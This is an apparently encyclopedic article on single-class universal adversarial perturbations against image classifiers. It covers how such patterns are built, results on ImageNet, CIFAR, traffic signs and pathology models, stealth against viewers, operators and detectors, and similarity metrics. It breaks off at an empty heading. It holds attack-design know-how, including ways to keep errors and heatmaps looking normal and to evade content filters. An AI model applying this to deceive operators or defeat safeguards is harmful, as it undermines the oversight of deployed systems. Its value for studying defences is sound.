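# Stealth and detection of universal adversarial perturbations that affect a single class

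## Universal perturbations and the single-class kind

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that makes an image classifier change its prediction on most images an attacker adds it to. A single-class universal perturbation is a variant that the attacker still adds to every image, but that is built to make the classifier misclassify mainly images of one chosen class or a small group of classes. The researchers who proposed the variant argued that it draws less suspicion than a pattern that causes errors across all classes.

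### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image, as an array of numbers, and outputs one label from a fixed list. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 values, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A neural network turns these values into a score, called a logit, for each label, and the predicted class is the label with the highest logit. An attacker who wants to change the prediction only has to raise another logit slightly above the leading one.

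An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye. The network labels the original correctly and mislabels the altered one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for a hardly perceptible change that maximised the network's error. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which target a model that is already trained and in use. NIST says that people still recognise an altered image as a member of its original class.

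In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation, based on a weighted sum, for why such a small change can matter. Suppose a score adds up $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of values, so it can be large for a photograph even when $\epsilon$ is small. Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that real networks, though not plain weighted sums, behave enough like them for the argument to apply, and a fast attack they derived from it fooled a wide variety of models. In one demonstration, they changed a network's label for a photograph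 by moving the pixel values by about one step of the 8-bit scale.

### One pattern for most images

Those early perturbations each fitted one image, so the attacker needed access to each new image and had to compute a new perturbation for it. An attacker computes a universal perturbation once, in advance, and then adds it to each image. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, a 2021 paper, identifies the single shared pattern as the only technical difference between the two. The practical difference is large because, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the images under attack.

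The formal condition comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Write $F(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, $\mu$ for the population of images it meets, and $\delta$ for the pattern. Then $\delta$ is universal if

$$F(x+\delta) \neq F(x) \ \text{ for most } x \sim \mu, \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

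*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) acknowledges that "most" has no natural cutoff. Papers instead report the fooling ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the pattern. This differs from an error rate because an image that the network already misclassified counts as fooled if its label changes to another wrong one, or even to the right one. The accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on perturbed ones in percentage points, avoids this problem. Some attackers also want a particular wrong label, called the sink class. The targeted fooling ratio counts only the images that the network assigns to that class after the pattern is added.

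The second half of the condition sets the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Size is usually measured by the maximum norm ($p = \infty$), which is the largest change to any single value. On the 0 to 255 scale, a budget of 10 lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 10, about 4% of the range. On a photograph this tends to look like faint grain or texture, most visible on a plain area such as a clear sky. Values can't leave the scale, so a pure white pixel can only get darker. Ten is a popular choice according to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021). Individual papers go as low as 8 and as high as 20, and some use a different norm, so the budget is worth checking before comparing any two results.

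Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that such patterns exist for six networks that were then at or near the state of the art. They went through 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then trimmed the pattern back to the budget. They tested the result on 50,000 images not used to build it. At a budget of 10, a single pattern per network changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of those images. Size alone does not explain this, because on one network random patterns of the same Euclidean length changed the labels of only 10% of the images, compared with 85% for the universal pattern. The attack needed little data, since a pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of the labels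 on another network. Patterns also carried over between networks to some extent, and the one built for VGG-19 changed the labels of more than half of the images on each of the other five.

Their explanation was that, for different images, the shortest changes that alter the label point in related directions, so a small shared pattern can work much better than a random one. A random pattern drawn from a space of 100 shared directions fooled nearly 38% of fresh images, compared with 10% for random patterns in general, though the optimised pattern fooled many more. When they examined the new labels on GoogLeNet, they found that most images fell into a few "dominant labels", although the procedure did not require this.

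Later models have the same weakness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked large models pre-trained on images of human tissue in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. With a budget of 20, one pattern cut the accuracy of the model it was built on to 12.27% on unseen images. Random noise within the same budget had a negligible effect.

### The single-class condition

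Even an ordinary universal perturbation does not affect every class equally. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added one to the images in CIFAR-10, which are small pictures in ten classes, and accuracy fell in every class except "bird", perhaps because the other images were being misclassified as "bird". But the attacker did not choose which class would escape.

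Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, made it the aim. Their full term is "class discriminative universal adversarial perturbation". Divide the images into those of the attacked class, $X_a$, and those of the other classes, $X_o$. The pattern $\delta$ must now satisfy

$$F(x+\delta) \neq F(x) \ \text{ for most } x \sim X_a,$$
$$F(x+\delta) = F(x) \ \text{ for most } x \sim X_o,$$

again with $\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$. The same $\delta$ appears in both lines. Zhang and colleagues grant that, strictly speaking, this is no longer a universal attack, since it does not try to fool the network on every class. They keep the name because the attacker still adds the pattern to all images.

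Changing the model's predictions on one class conflicts with preserving them on the others, because a $\delta$ that changes the logits of a frog image also changes those of a truck image. The attacker can limit this effect but not eliminate it. The resulting drop in accuracy on the other classes is the spillover, and its size determines whether "single-class" is a fair description of a given perturbation.

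A stricter version also specifies which wrong class the network should predict. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built perturbations that make a network classify images from one source class as one sink class. In their illustration, the network classifies a right-turn sign as a left-turn sign, while its labels for the other signs stay the same.

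### Two meanings of "class-specific"

Papers use "class-specific", "class-wise" and similar terms for two different things, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge both the threat and the evidence.

An attacker trains a class-wise pattern on images of one class and adds it only to images of that class, so a ten-class problem needs ten patterns. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Gupta, Sinha and colleagues instead computed the patterns directly from a network's weights, without training images, and reached fooling ratios of 34% to 51% on ImageNet networks. The attacker still has to know the true class of each image before choosing a pattern. For this reason, the 2021 paper on class-wise training says that such patterns cannot serve as an attack in practice, and uses them to harden models instead.

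That is a little too strong, because Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who targets one particular patient and already knows the diagnostic category of the specimen. Gupta and colleagues give another exception, in which the attacker always adds the pattern for one class, whatever the image shows, to stop the network from ever predicting that class. Such an attacker could, for example, get an indecent image past a content filter.

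Still, neither exception yields a single-class perturbation in the sense used here, because training a class-wise pattern does nothing to protect the other classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a pattern without that protection, using only images from five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by 63.20 points on the five attacked classes and by 53.67 points on the other 95. Benz and colleagues likewise found that their class-wise patterns attack other classes very effectively.

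The pathology study is the one report that points the other way. Its class-wise patterns cut accuracy on their own class from 97.37% to 29.80% on unseen images, and Wang and colleagues say they had little effect on other tissue types, even though the training objective they describe only maximises error on the chosen class. Perhaps tissue classes lie further apart for those models than everyday objects do for a small network. It would be unwise to expect the same selectivity elsewhere. Selectivity should be judged by how much accuracy drops on the other classes when the same pattern is added to their images, not by the term a paper uses. Even the survey by Zhang and colleagues lists Gupta's class-wise patterns under the "class-discriminative" heading.

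An attacker who does not know each image's class in advance, such as someone tampering with a camera feed, needs a single-class perturbation to target one class. The attacker adds the same pattern to every image, and the network's response determines which images are misclassified.

### Three observers

Calling an attack stealthy means little until one says who is looking.

Visual stealth is how hard it is for a person viewing the image to notice the perturbation. It depends heavily on the budget: in the pathology experiments, a larger budget made the attack both stronger and easier to see. Even a small budget doesn't guarantee stealth, though. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) notes that norm-limited patterns often look like irregular noise that people perceive easily. It also describes attackers who disguise the change as a sticker or graffiti,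 so that people see it without finding it suspicious.

Another observer is a person who watches the model's outputs, such as an operator who reads error reports and may never look at the pictures. Behavioural stealth is how hard it is for this person to notice the attack from predictions and errors alone. The case for single-class perturbations depends on this kind of stealth. Zhang and colleagues argue that a sudden failure on every class looks suspicious, whereas failure on a single class may be mistaken for a weak spot in the network.

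The last observer is an automatic detector, a program that examines inputs, or the network's internal response to them, and flags suspected attacks. Detector stealth is the share of perturbed inputs that the detector fails to flag at a stated false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags. Detector stealth is meaningless without that rate, because a detector can catch every attack by flagging every input.

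Success against one observer does not carry over to the others. Random noise at a budget of 20 may well catch a viewer's eye, but it leaves the predictions almost untouched, so a person reading the outputs has nothing to notice. The 2016 paper made an inference across observers when it suggested that universal perturbations would be relatively difficult to detect because they are so small. Small changes may indeed escape a viewer. But a universal perturbation also repeats the same pattern in image after image, and that regularity gives a program something to learn. Zhang and colleagues mention a defence that includes a classifier trained to recognise it. (Detection is no easy way out in general: NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them.)

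The single-class condition restricts how the perturbation changes the network's predictions. It does not limit how the pattern looks or what statistical trace it leaves. The only such limit is the budget, which also applies to ordinary universal perturbations. The attacker adds the pattern to every image, including those the network still labels correctly, so a detector that inspects the inputs has as many perturbed images to work with as it would under an attack on all classes.

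## Why an attack on one class may raise less suspicion, and how selective it is

An attack on a single class may raise less suspicion than an ordinary universal perturbation, which can change most of a network's labels. When Zhang and colleagues built patterns against all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a budget of 10, the patterns changed between 85.9% and 94.2% of the labels on the four networks they tried. A user who saw the pictures next to those labels would need only a handful to conclude that the system had broken. An attacker who wants the network to make one particular mistake, such as missing aircraft, gains nothing from the other errors, and they may reveal the attack.

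If the pattern broke only one class, most of that evidence would disappear. Images of every other class would keep their usual labels, so an observer would see nothing wrong until an image of the attacked class appeared. On a network with 1,000 equally common classes, a perfectly selective attack on one of them could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Repeated failures on that class could still be mistaken for an ordinary weakness of the network, because networks are normally worse at some classes than at others. Without an attack, VGG16, one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked, correctly labels only 56.7% of images in a group of three "space objects" classes, compared with 71.6% of images in the remaining classes.

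Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack on one class may raise less suspicion, but they did not test this. Their experiments measure how accuracy changes on the attacked classes and on the others. They did not ask people to watch a classifier's output and report when it started to look wrong, and they did not run a detector on the perturbed images. Benz and colleagues wrote that an attack on all classes makes it obvious to an observer that a system is under attack, but their study had no observers either. Later papers have repeated the idea without adding evidence. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) repeats it when describing the method of Benz and colleagues, and Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), in *SingleADV*, give it as one of their reasons for attacking a single class.

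The argument depends on whether images from other classes keep their labels, which can be measured. According to the abstract of a follow-up paper, *Enhanced covertness class discriminative universal adversarial perturbations* (2023), existing patterns change the labels of too many of these images, which increases the risk of discovery.

### Why the two goals conflict

Training a perturbation only on the attacked classes does not make it selective. Zhang and colleagues built one from five CIFAR-100 classes without protecting the other 95, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 2.0% on the five classes and 16.8% on the rest.

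They leave the theoretical reason open. A likely one is that some directions work on many classes at once, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. If nothing in the training penalises the use of such a direction, the training will probably find it. An experiment by Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. When they left out the part of the training that protects the other classes, the patterns pushed 98.0% of the attacked images on ImageNet into the sink class, but also 74.5% of the images from other classes. On CIFAR-10, where it hardly mattered what the image showed, the two figures were 99.6% and 98.7%.

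To make the attack selective, Zhang and colleagues gave each group of images its own loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For images of the attacked classes, the loss falls as the score of the original label falls, but only until another label overtakes it, so images that the network already mislabels stop influencing the pattern. For images of the other classes, an ordinary classification loss penalises any move away from the original label. Each training batch contains equal numbers of images from the two groups. With this training, the drop was 48.8 points on the five attacked classes and 17.3 points on the rest. Compared with the unprotected pattern, the drop was 14.4 points smaller on the attacked classes and 36.4 points smaller on the others.

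The attack was sensitive to the balance between attacked and other classes in each batch. When batches were drawn at random, only about one image in 20 came from an attacked class, and the attack nearly vanished, with drops of 8.0 points on the attacked classes and 1.8 on the others. Reweighting the losses to correct the imbalance restored the attack, though the other classes were affected slightly more than with half-and-half batches. The cap on the reward mattered even more. When Zhang and colleagues used uncapped losses for the attacked classes, the drop on the other classes stayed between 47 and 51 points despite the protective loss.

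An attacker can also choose how strongly to protect the other classes. Benz and colleagues varied the weight of the protective loss for one pair of classes on each of two datasets. On ImageNet, where the pair was "photocopier" and "castle", the lowest weight sent 98.0% of photocopier images into the sink class, along with 60.6% of all other images. A higher weight still sent 90.0% of photocopier images there but only 9.0% of the rest, and at the highest weight the attack failed completely. The trade-off was much worse for the attacker on CIFAR-10, where reducing the share of other images sent to the sink class to 15.3% also reduced success on the attacked class to 70.8%. Each published result therefore shows only one possible trade-off, and an attacker who tunes the weight for an easy class can do better than the averages in these papers.

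### Results on ImageNet by network and class

In their largest test, Zhang and colleagues attacked groups of three ImageNet classes on four networks. Each cell below gives the accuracy drop in percentage points, for the attacked group before the slash and for the other 997 classes after it.

| Attacked group | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 69.3 / 17.7 | 72.0 / 17.2 | 65.3 / 16.8 | 78.7 / 16.1 |
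| Sharks | 53.3 / 16.8 | 55.3 / 16.1 | 66.7 / 16.1 | 61.3 / 12.9 |
| Frogs | 46.0 / 19.5 | 42.0 / 18.0 | 52.0 / 18.5 | 48.0 / 17.2 |
| Racket, radiator, radio | 42.7 / 18.5 | 37.3 / 17.3 | 46.7 / 17.1 | 44.0 / 14.4 |
| Space objects | 20.0 / 18.5 | 26.6 / 20.0 | 43.3 / 20.4 | 36.7 / 16.7 |

The spillover onto other classes varies little, from 12.9 to 20.4 points across networks and groups, while the drop on the attacked classes ranges from 20.0 to 78.7 points. How selective a pattern looks therefore depends mostly on how easy its class is to attack.

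Aircraft on ResNet152 is the best case for the attacker, with accuracy falling from 86.0% to 7.3% on aircraft and from 78.3% to 62.2% on the other classes. Even here, the network lost about a fifth of its correct answers on classes the attacker meant to leave alone. Those classes supply nearly all the images, so the unintended errors far outnumber the intended ones. The weakest case is space objects on VGG16, where the two drops differ by only 1.5 points and the perturbation was in practice a mild attack on every class. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so the three classes in this group have 150 images, and 1.5 points is about two of them.

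Results on CIFAR-100 varied just as much. Zhang and colleagues attacked each of its 20 families of related classes separately. On VGG19, large natural outdoor scenes lost 70.8 points with a spillover of 13.1, but flowers lost only 33.8 with a spillover of 20.6. Gupta and colleagues also found large differences between classes. On VGG-16, their class-wise patterns changed 46% of labels on average, but fewer than 20% in 77 of the classes and more than 80% in 37. The figure for a given class differed by only about 11 points on average between VGG-16 and ResNet-18, so the difficulty seems to depend largely on the class itself. A defender could therefore work out in advance which classes are most exposed.

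The size of the attacked group also affects how selective the attack is. On CIFAR-100 with VGG19, attacking about 20 classes instead of five reduced the drop on them from 54.5 to 36.7 points and raised the spillover from 17.0 to 23.3. The much lower spillover of 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 came from attacking seven of the ten classes, which left only three to protect. When Zhang and colleagues attacked three classes and protected seven, the spillover was between 14.7 and 21.8 points.

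Selective patterns may also be easier to see. The selective ImageNet patterns in the table had a budget of 15, whereas the all-class patterns that changed up to 94.2% of labels had a budget of 10. If selective patterns need the larger budget, then an attack that is harder to notice in the outputs is easier to notice in the pictures. Zhang and colleagues don't settle this, since they don't compare selective and all-class patterns at the same budget on ImageNet. They also show only magnified patterns and no perturbed photographs, because they say people would not perceive the change.

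Other results suggest that a single-class attack needs only a modest perturbation budget. When Benz and colleagues varied the budget on ImageNet, success on the attacked class climbed steeply between 2.5 and 10 and then levelled off at around 90%, while the share of other images classified as the sink class kept rising. Abdukhamidov and colleagues used a budget of only 7.

All the figures so far assume that the attacker can use the network under attack to compute the pattern. Having a lot of data matters less. With 100 training images per class, less than a tenth of those available, Zhang and colleagues still got a drop of 52.0 points on aircraft with ResNet50, and a spillover of 14.6. Moving a pattern to a different network hurt selectivity more. On VGG16, the gap between the drop on aircraft and the spillover was 51.7 points for a pattern built on VGG16 itself and 29.3 for one built on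 ResNet152. (Their transfer table lists the clean accuracy of the network that the pattern came from, so the separate drops may be several points off, but correcting for this leaves the gap at about 28.) A pattern built on VGG16 had little effect on ResNet152 for any class. An attacker who has to guess which network is in use should expect a weaker or less selective attack than the table shows.

### From one class into one sink class

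Benz and colleagues also required their patterns to move images into a chosen sink class. They tested ten randomly chosen pairs of classes on each of five datasets, using a budget of 15, and added each pattern to the test images of all classes. The table gives the share of images classified as the sink class, averaged over the ten pairs. The ranges cover the different networks.

| Dataset | Content | Attacked class into sink | Other classes into sink |
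|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | 78.3–86.7% | 1.2–1.6% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 73.2–77.2% | 13.7–17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures, 10 classes | 78.6–81.7% | 18.8–24.7% |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images of land, 10 classes | 94.2–95.9% | 26.6–30.6% |
| YCB | Household objects for robots to handle, 98 classes | 99.5–99.8% | 27.5–31.9% |

Attacks on traffic signs were by far the most selective. One pattern made VGG-16 classify 89.0% of "turn right ahead" signs as "turn left ahead", but only 0.2% of all other signs. Benz and colleagues suspect that this is because signs of the same class look so much alike, which makes it easier for one pattern to affect only them. If they are right, the danger is greatest for systems that recognise standardised objects, and the traffic-sign result is weak evidence about systems that sort ordinary photographs.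 At the other extreme, a pattern meant to make satellite images of rivers be classified as highways worked 99.2% of the time on one network, but also caused 56.3% of the other images to be classified as highways.

The right-hand column understates the spillover because it counts only errors into the sink class. Suppose a pattern meant to turn trucks into horses also makes the network label a ship as an airplane. The column omits this error because the label is not "horse", but the accuracy drop that Zhang and colleagues use would include it. The 17.6% for VGG-16 on ImageNet in this study is therefore not comparable with the drops of about 18 points in theirs, even though the numbers are close.

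The column may leave out little relabelling, because the protective loss penalises every kind, not just relabelling into the sink class. But it is hard to tell how much, because Benz and colleagues give no accuracy for the other classes. Without it, even the 1.2% for traffic signs is close to a lower limit. The figures for single ImageNet pairs are also coarse, since each class has 50 test images and one image changes the result for the attacked class by two points.

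The perturbation became less selective when it had to send three ImageNet classes into the same sink class. Average success fell to between 62.0% and 69.5%, and the share of other images classified as the sink class rose to between 20.8% and 28.7%. A printable version, a round patch placed in the scene, is plainly visible. In its three tests, the patch sent between 80% and 96% of the attacked class into the sink class, along with between 41.6% and 44.9% of all other images.

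### Keeping the explanation normal as well

A person who doubts a label may check a heatmap, which many systems can produce to show the parts of the image that contributed most to the label. Universal perturbations tend to disturb these heatmaps, and an analyst could take a map that highlights empty background as a sign of tampering. Abdukhamidov and colleagues designed SingleADV to remove that clue. In addition to the two aims that Zhang and colleagues balanced, SingleADV's training tries to keep the heatmap of each perturbed image close to that of the clean one.

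They tested it on ImageNet with four networks and three programs that produce heatmaps (CAM, Grad and MASK). The attacks aimed to make the networks label pandas as "cat", dogs as "goose" and cups as "wolf". On average, the network gave the intended wrong label to 74% of the attacked images. To compare heatmaps, they divided the area that both maps mark as important by the area that at least one of them marks. This overlap was above 60% for CAM and Grad and lower for MASK, compared with less than 30% for an earlier attack that did not account for heatmaps.

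Abdukhamidov and colleagues treat an overlap of 50% or more as credible, which is a convention from object detection. Only the researchers themselves judged the maps by eye. A heatmap that correctly outlines the dog might reassure an analyst who checks only which part of the image the network used, but not one who can see that the picture shows a dog and is labeled "goose". The researchers also suggest that running several heatmap programs at once could expose the attack, because an attacker would have to fool all of them together.

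They measure the effect on other classes by a "leakage rate", the share of test images from those classes that the network misclassifies when the pattern is present. This rate averaged 33%, compared with 36% for the earlier attack. A preprint of the same work, *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023), gives the results for each network. The CAM results appear below, next to each network's ordinary error rate on ImageNet.

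| Network | Attacked images given the intended wrong label | Leakage rate | Error rate without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 81% | 32% | 28.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 35% | 25.1% |
| DenseNet-169 | 74% | 34% | 23.8% |
| Inception-V3 | 63% | 30% | 22.1% |

The last column makes the leakage rate hard to interpret, because that rate counts every misclassified image, including those that the network gets wrong without the pattern. If the test images were an ordinary sample, the pattern added only about 3 to 10 points of error on the other classes, which would be better selectivity than Zhang and colleagues achieved, and at half their budget. If the network had labelled all the test images correctly beforehand, the pattern caused the whole 30% to 35%, about twice as much as Zhang and colleagues' pattern did. Abdukhamidov and colleagues mention selecting images that the network classified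 correctly with at least 60% confidence. They say they did this to get accurate gradients, which suggests that they mean the images used to build the pattern, but they don't make clear whether they filtered the test images too.

The comparison with the earlier attack holds on either reading if both attacks were tested on the same images, but an advantage of three points is small. In their limitations section, Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on other classes was "not extensively considered". They also attacked a phone app's scene-recognition model without being able to inspect how it worked, and changed about 30% to 50% of its labels on the attacked class. They report only success on the attacked class for that test, so it gives no evidence that the attack is selective under the conditions an outside attacker would face.

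### Patterns added only to their own class

Some results seem to show selectivity but come from experiments that never added the pattern to images of other classes. The fooling ratios that Gupta and colleagues report are an example, so they measure the attack's strength but not its effect on other classes. That effect matters for their proposed attack on a content filter, because a pattern added to every image might disturb many other predictions.

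The pathology study is harder to interpret. Its journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared patterns made for one image, one class or all classes, using images of colorectal tissue. The single-image pattern reduced accuracy from 97.37% to zero on the images used in training, but left it at 95.00% on new ones. With the class-wise patterns, accuracy was 1.42% on training images and 29.80% on new ones. With the all-class pattern, it was 14.10% on training images and 12.27% on new ones.

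The difference between 1.42% and 29.80% arises because a pattern built from a narrow set of images partly fits the peculiarities of those images, so its success on them exaggerates its effect on new ones. The broad pattern did not weaken in this way, and it was the stronger of the two on unseen tissue. That comparison is not quite fair to the class-wise pattern, because Wang and colleagues trained the broad one with a different loss function, designed to scramble the model's internal description of the image. The broad pattern worked less well on smooth muscle, which they attribute to that tissue's dense and uniform texture.

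The study's account of selectivity is inconsistent. According to the results section, each pattern was added to images of its own class, and no figure there supports the remark that other tissue types were little affected. According to the methods section, the test images came from both inside and outside the attacked class. If the 29.80% included images from outside the class, accuracy on those images must have collapsed too, and the remark would be wrong. More likely, 29.80% is an average over the nine tissue classes, each with its own pattern, since the starting point of 97.37% matches the model's accuracy on the whole dataset. In that case the figure measures how well the patterns work on their own classes, and the only evidence of selectivity is that one unsupported remark. Until someone publishes accuracy on the other eight classes with the same pattern added, it would be wrong to cite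 this study as an example of a highly selective attack.

### Attempts to reduce the spillover

*Enhanced covertness class discriminative universal adversarial perturbations* describes a way to reduce spillover, the attack's unintended effect on other classes. The training alternates between the attacked classes and the others, and includes a term that keeps the network's scores for the other classes close to their original values. Compared with a baseline method, this widened the gap between the two groups' fooling ratios by 9.46 points on ResNet-20 and 6.94 on VGG-16. However, the gap can widen because the spillover shrinks or because the attack gets stronger, and only a reduction in spillover would make the attack less conspicuous. On traffic signs, a variant that spreads one class over several sink classes reached average gaps of 81.89 points on ResNet-20 and 76.33 on VGG-16, which again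 shows how well signs suit such attacks.

Stealthy-UAP aims to hide the attack both from people who look at the pictures and from people who look at the errors. *Optimizing stealthiness in universal adversarial perturbations via class-selective and perceptual similarity metrics*, a manuscript for which the journal PeerJ Computer Science has invited reviewers, describes the method. It combines an attack on chosen classes with a visual similarity score that, like the widely used LPIPS score, relies on a pre-trained network. According to the abstract, the patterns are imperceptible to human observers and improve on existing methods in both stealth and effectiveness. These are only claims for now, because the abstract contains no figures and mentions no test with human viewers.

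## Measuring whether people can see the perturbation

When researchers call a perturbation imperceptible, they usually support the claim with a computed score and less often with a test on viewers. Scores are very easy to compute, and attackers can build one into the training, as in Stealthy-UAP. But each score measures something narrower than visibility, and how well it matches what viewers notice depends on the attack and on how the viewers look at the image.

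### Norms and PSNR

Write $\delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th of an image's $N$ colour values. The maximum norm and the Euclidean norm are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i^2}.$$

The maximum norm ignores how many values change. A pattern that shifts one value by 10 has the same maximum norm as one that shifts all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph by 10. The Euclidean norm takes every change into account but ignores how the changes are arranged. It is about 3,880 for a pattern that moves every value in the photograph up or down by 10. It is the same for turning a black square of just under 9 by 9 pixels white, which most viewers would notice.

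The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared change, or mean squared error (MSE), in decibels. With 255 as the largest possible value, the standard formula, as in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025), becomes

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value moves by plus or minus 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/100)$, or about 28.1 dB. A budget of $\epsilon$ therefore sets a minimum PSNR of $20\log_{10}(255/\epsilon)$. For the budgets of 7 and 15 that researchers have used for single-class patterns, the minimums are 31.2 and 24.6 dB. A pattern that uses its full budget almost everywhere will have a PSNR close to the minimum, so reporting its PSNR adds little information beyond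 the budget.

For images of equal size, PSNR depends only on the Euclidean norm and has the same weakness. It is 28.1 dB for the white square, for a photograph with every value raised by 10, which just looks a little brighter, and for one with blotches of colour 10 steps above or below the original.

How visible a perturbation is depends largely on its spatial frequency, which is how quickly the pattern varies from one pixel to the next. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compared universal patterns confined to different frequency bands. Low-frequency patterns left patches of false colour, while patterns in the middle and high bands produced fine textures that were harder to notice. *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) likewise found that patterns with coloured blobs were easier to see than other patterns, even though their maximum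 norm was small. In both papers, the researchers judged visibility by inspecting examples themselves.

A small test with viewers also shows that attacks with equal budgets can differ greatly in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16. Ten participants each had to pick the 20 most altered images out of 40. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 images were altered and participants had to pick half of them, so the average had to be 50%, and the 30% doesn't measure how often people would notice those attacks in ordinary use.

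Papers on universal perturbations have tended to treat small perturbations as invisible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described their patterns as "quasi-imperceptible to the human eye". A decade later, *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) still defines a pattern's "visibility" as its mean squared error, so lower visibility in its results means a lower error.

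### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window. For a window $x$ of the original and the same window $y$ of the altered image, it uses the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

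SSIM stays high when the altered window keeps the original's structure. Raising every value in a mid-grey area by 10 leaves it at about 0.997. Adding an unrelated pattern of plus or minus 10 has a larger effect in smooth areas. With the usual constants, SSIM drops to about 0.52 in a patch of sky whose values have a standard deviation of 5, but only to 0.98 in a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 50. This matches what people see, since grain shows on a plain wall and disappears in foliage. Averaging SSIM over the whole image can mislead, because a photograph that is nine-tenths grass and one-tenth sky would score about 0.93 even if viewers could notice the perturbation in the sky.

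LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares images through the internal responses of a neural network trained to classify photographs. At each layer $l$, the network produces a grid of responses with height $H_l$ and width $W_l$. LPIPS normalises the responses to the two images ($\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}_0$), weights the differences by $w_l$ and adds them up:

$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{0,hw}) \right\|_2^2.$$

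An LPIPS distance of zero means no difference between two images. The weights in LPIPS were fitted to human judgements, in which people saw a picture with two distorted versions and chose the closer one. On ordinary distortions, LPIPS agrees with people better than SSIM or the Euclidean norm does. Adversarial perturbations, however, are designed to disturb the kind of network that LPIPS relies on.

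In 2023, the German organisation appliedAI tested whether LPIPS can still compare different types of attack. It used photographs from ten ImageNet classes to attack a VGG network with PGD, a standard attack under the maximum norm, and with two "Wasserstein" attacks, which limit how much pixel brightness the attacker moves around the image. It also made control images by adding to each photograph a perturbation computed for a different one. The controls looked much like the adversarial images, but with PGD the network misclassified 7.2% of the controls and 99% of the adversarial images.

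If LPIPS measured only visible change, the adversarial images and the controls should have received similar distances from their originals. With a VGG network, LPIPS gave the adversarial images larger distances, and the two distributions were 0.181 apart. With AlexNet, the gap for PGD shrank to 0.005, but the Wasserstein attacks still distorted the distances. appliedAI concluded that LPIPS cannot rank different types of attack by visibility and that human surveys are still needed.

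An evaluator can still use LPIPS to compare patterns from one type of attack, preferably computing it with a network unrelated to the one under attack. Checking LPIPS for bias is harder with universal perturbations, because appliedAI's control doesn't work when a pattern is designed to fool the network on other photographs. A mirrored copy of the pattern might serve as the control instead, if the evaluator first confirms that the copy does not fool the network.

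### Newer measures

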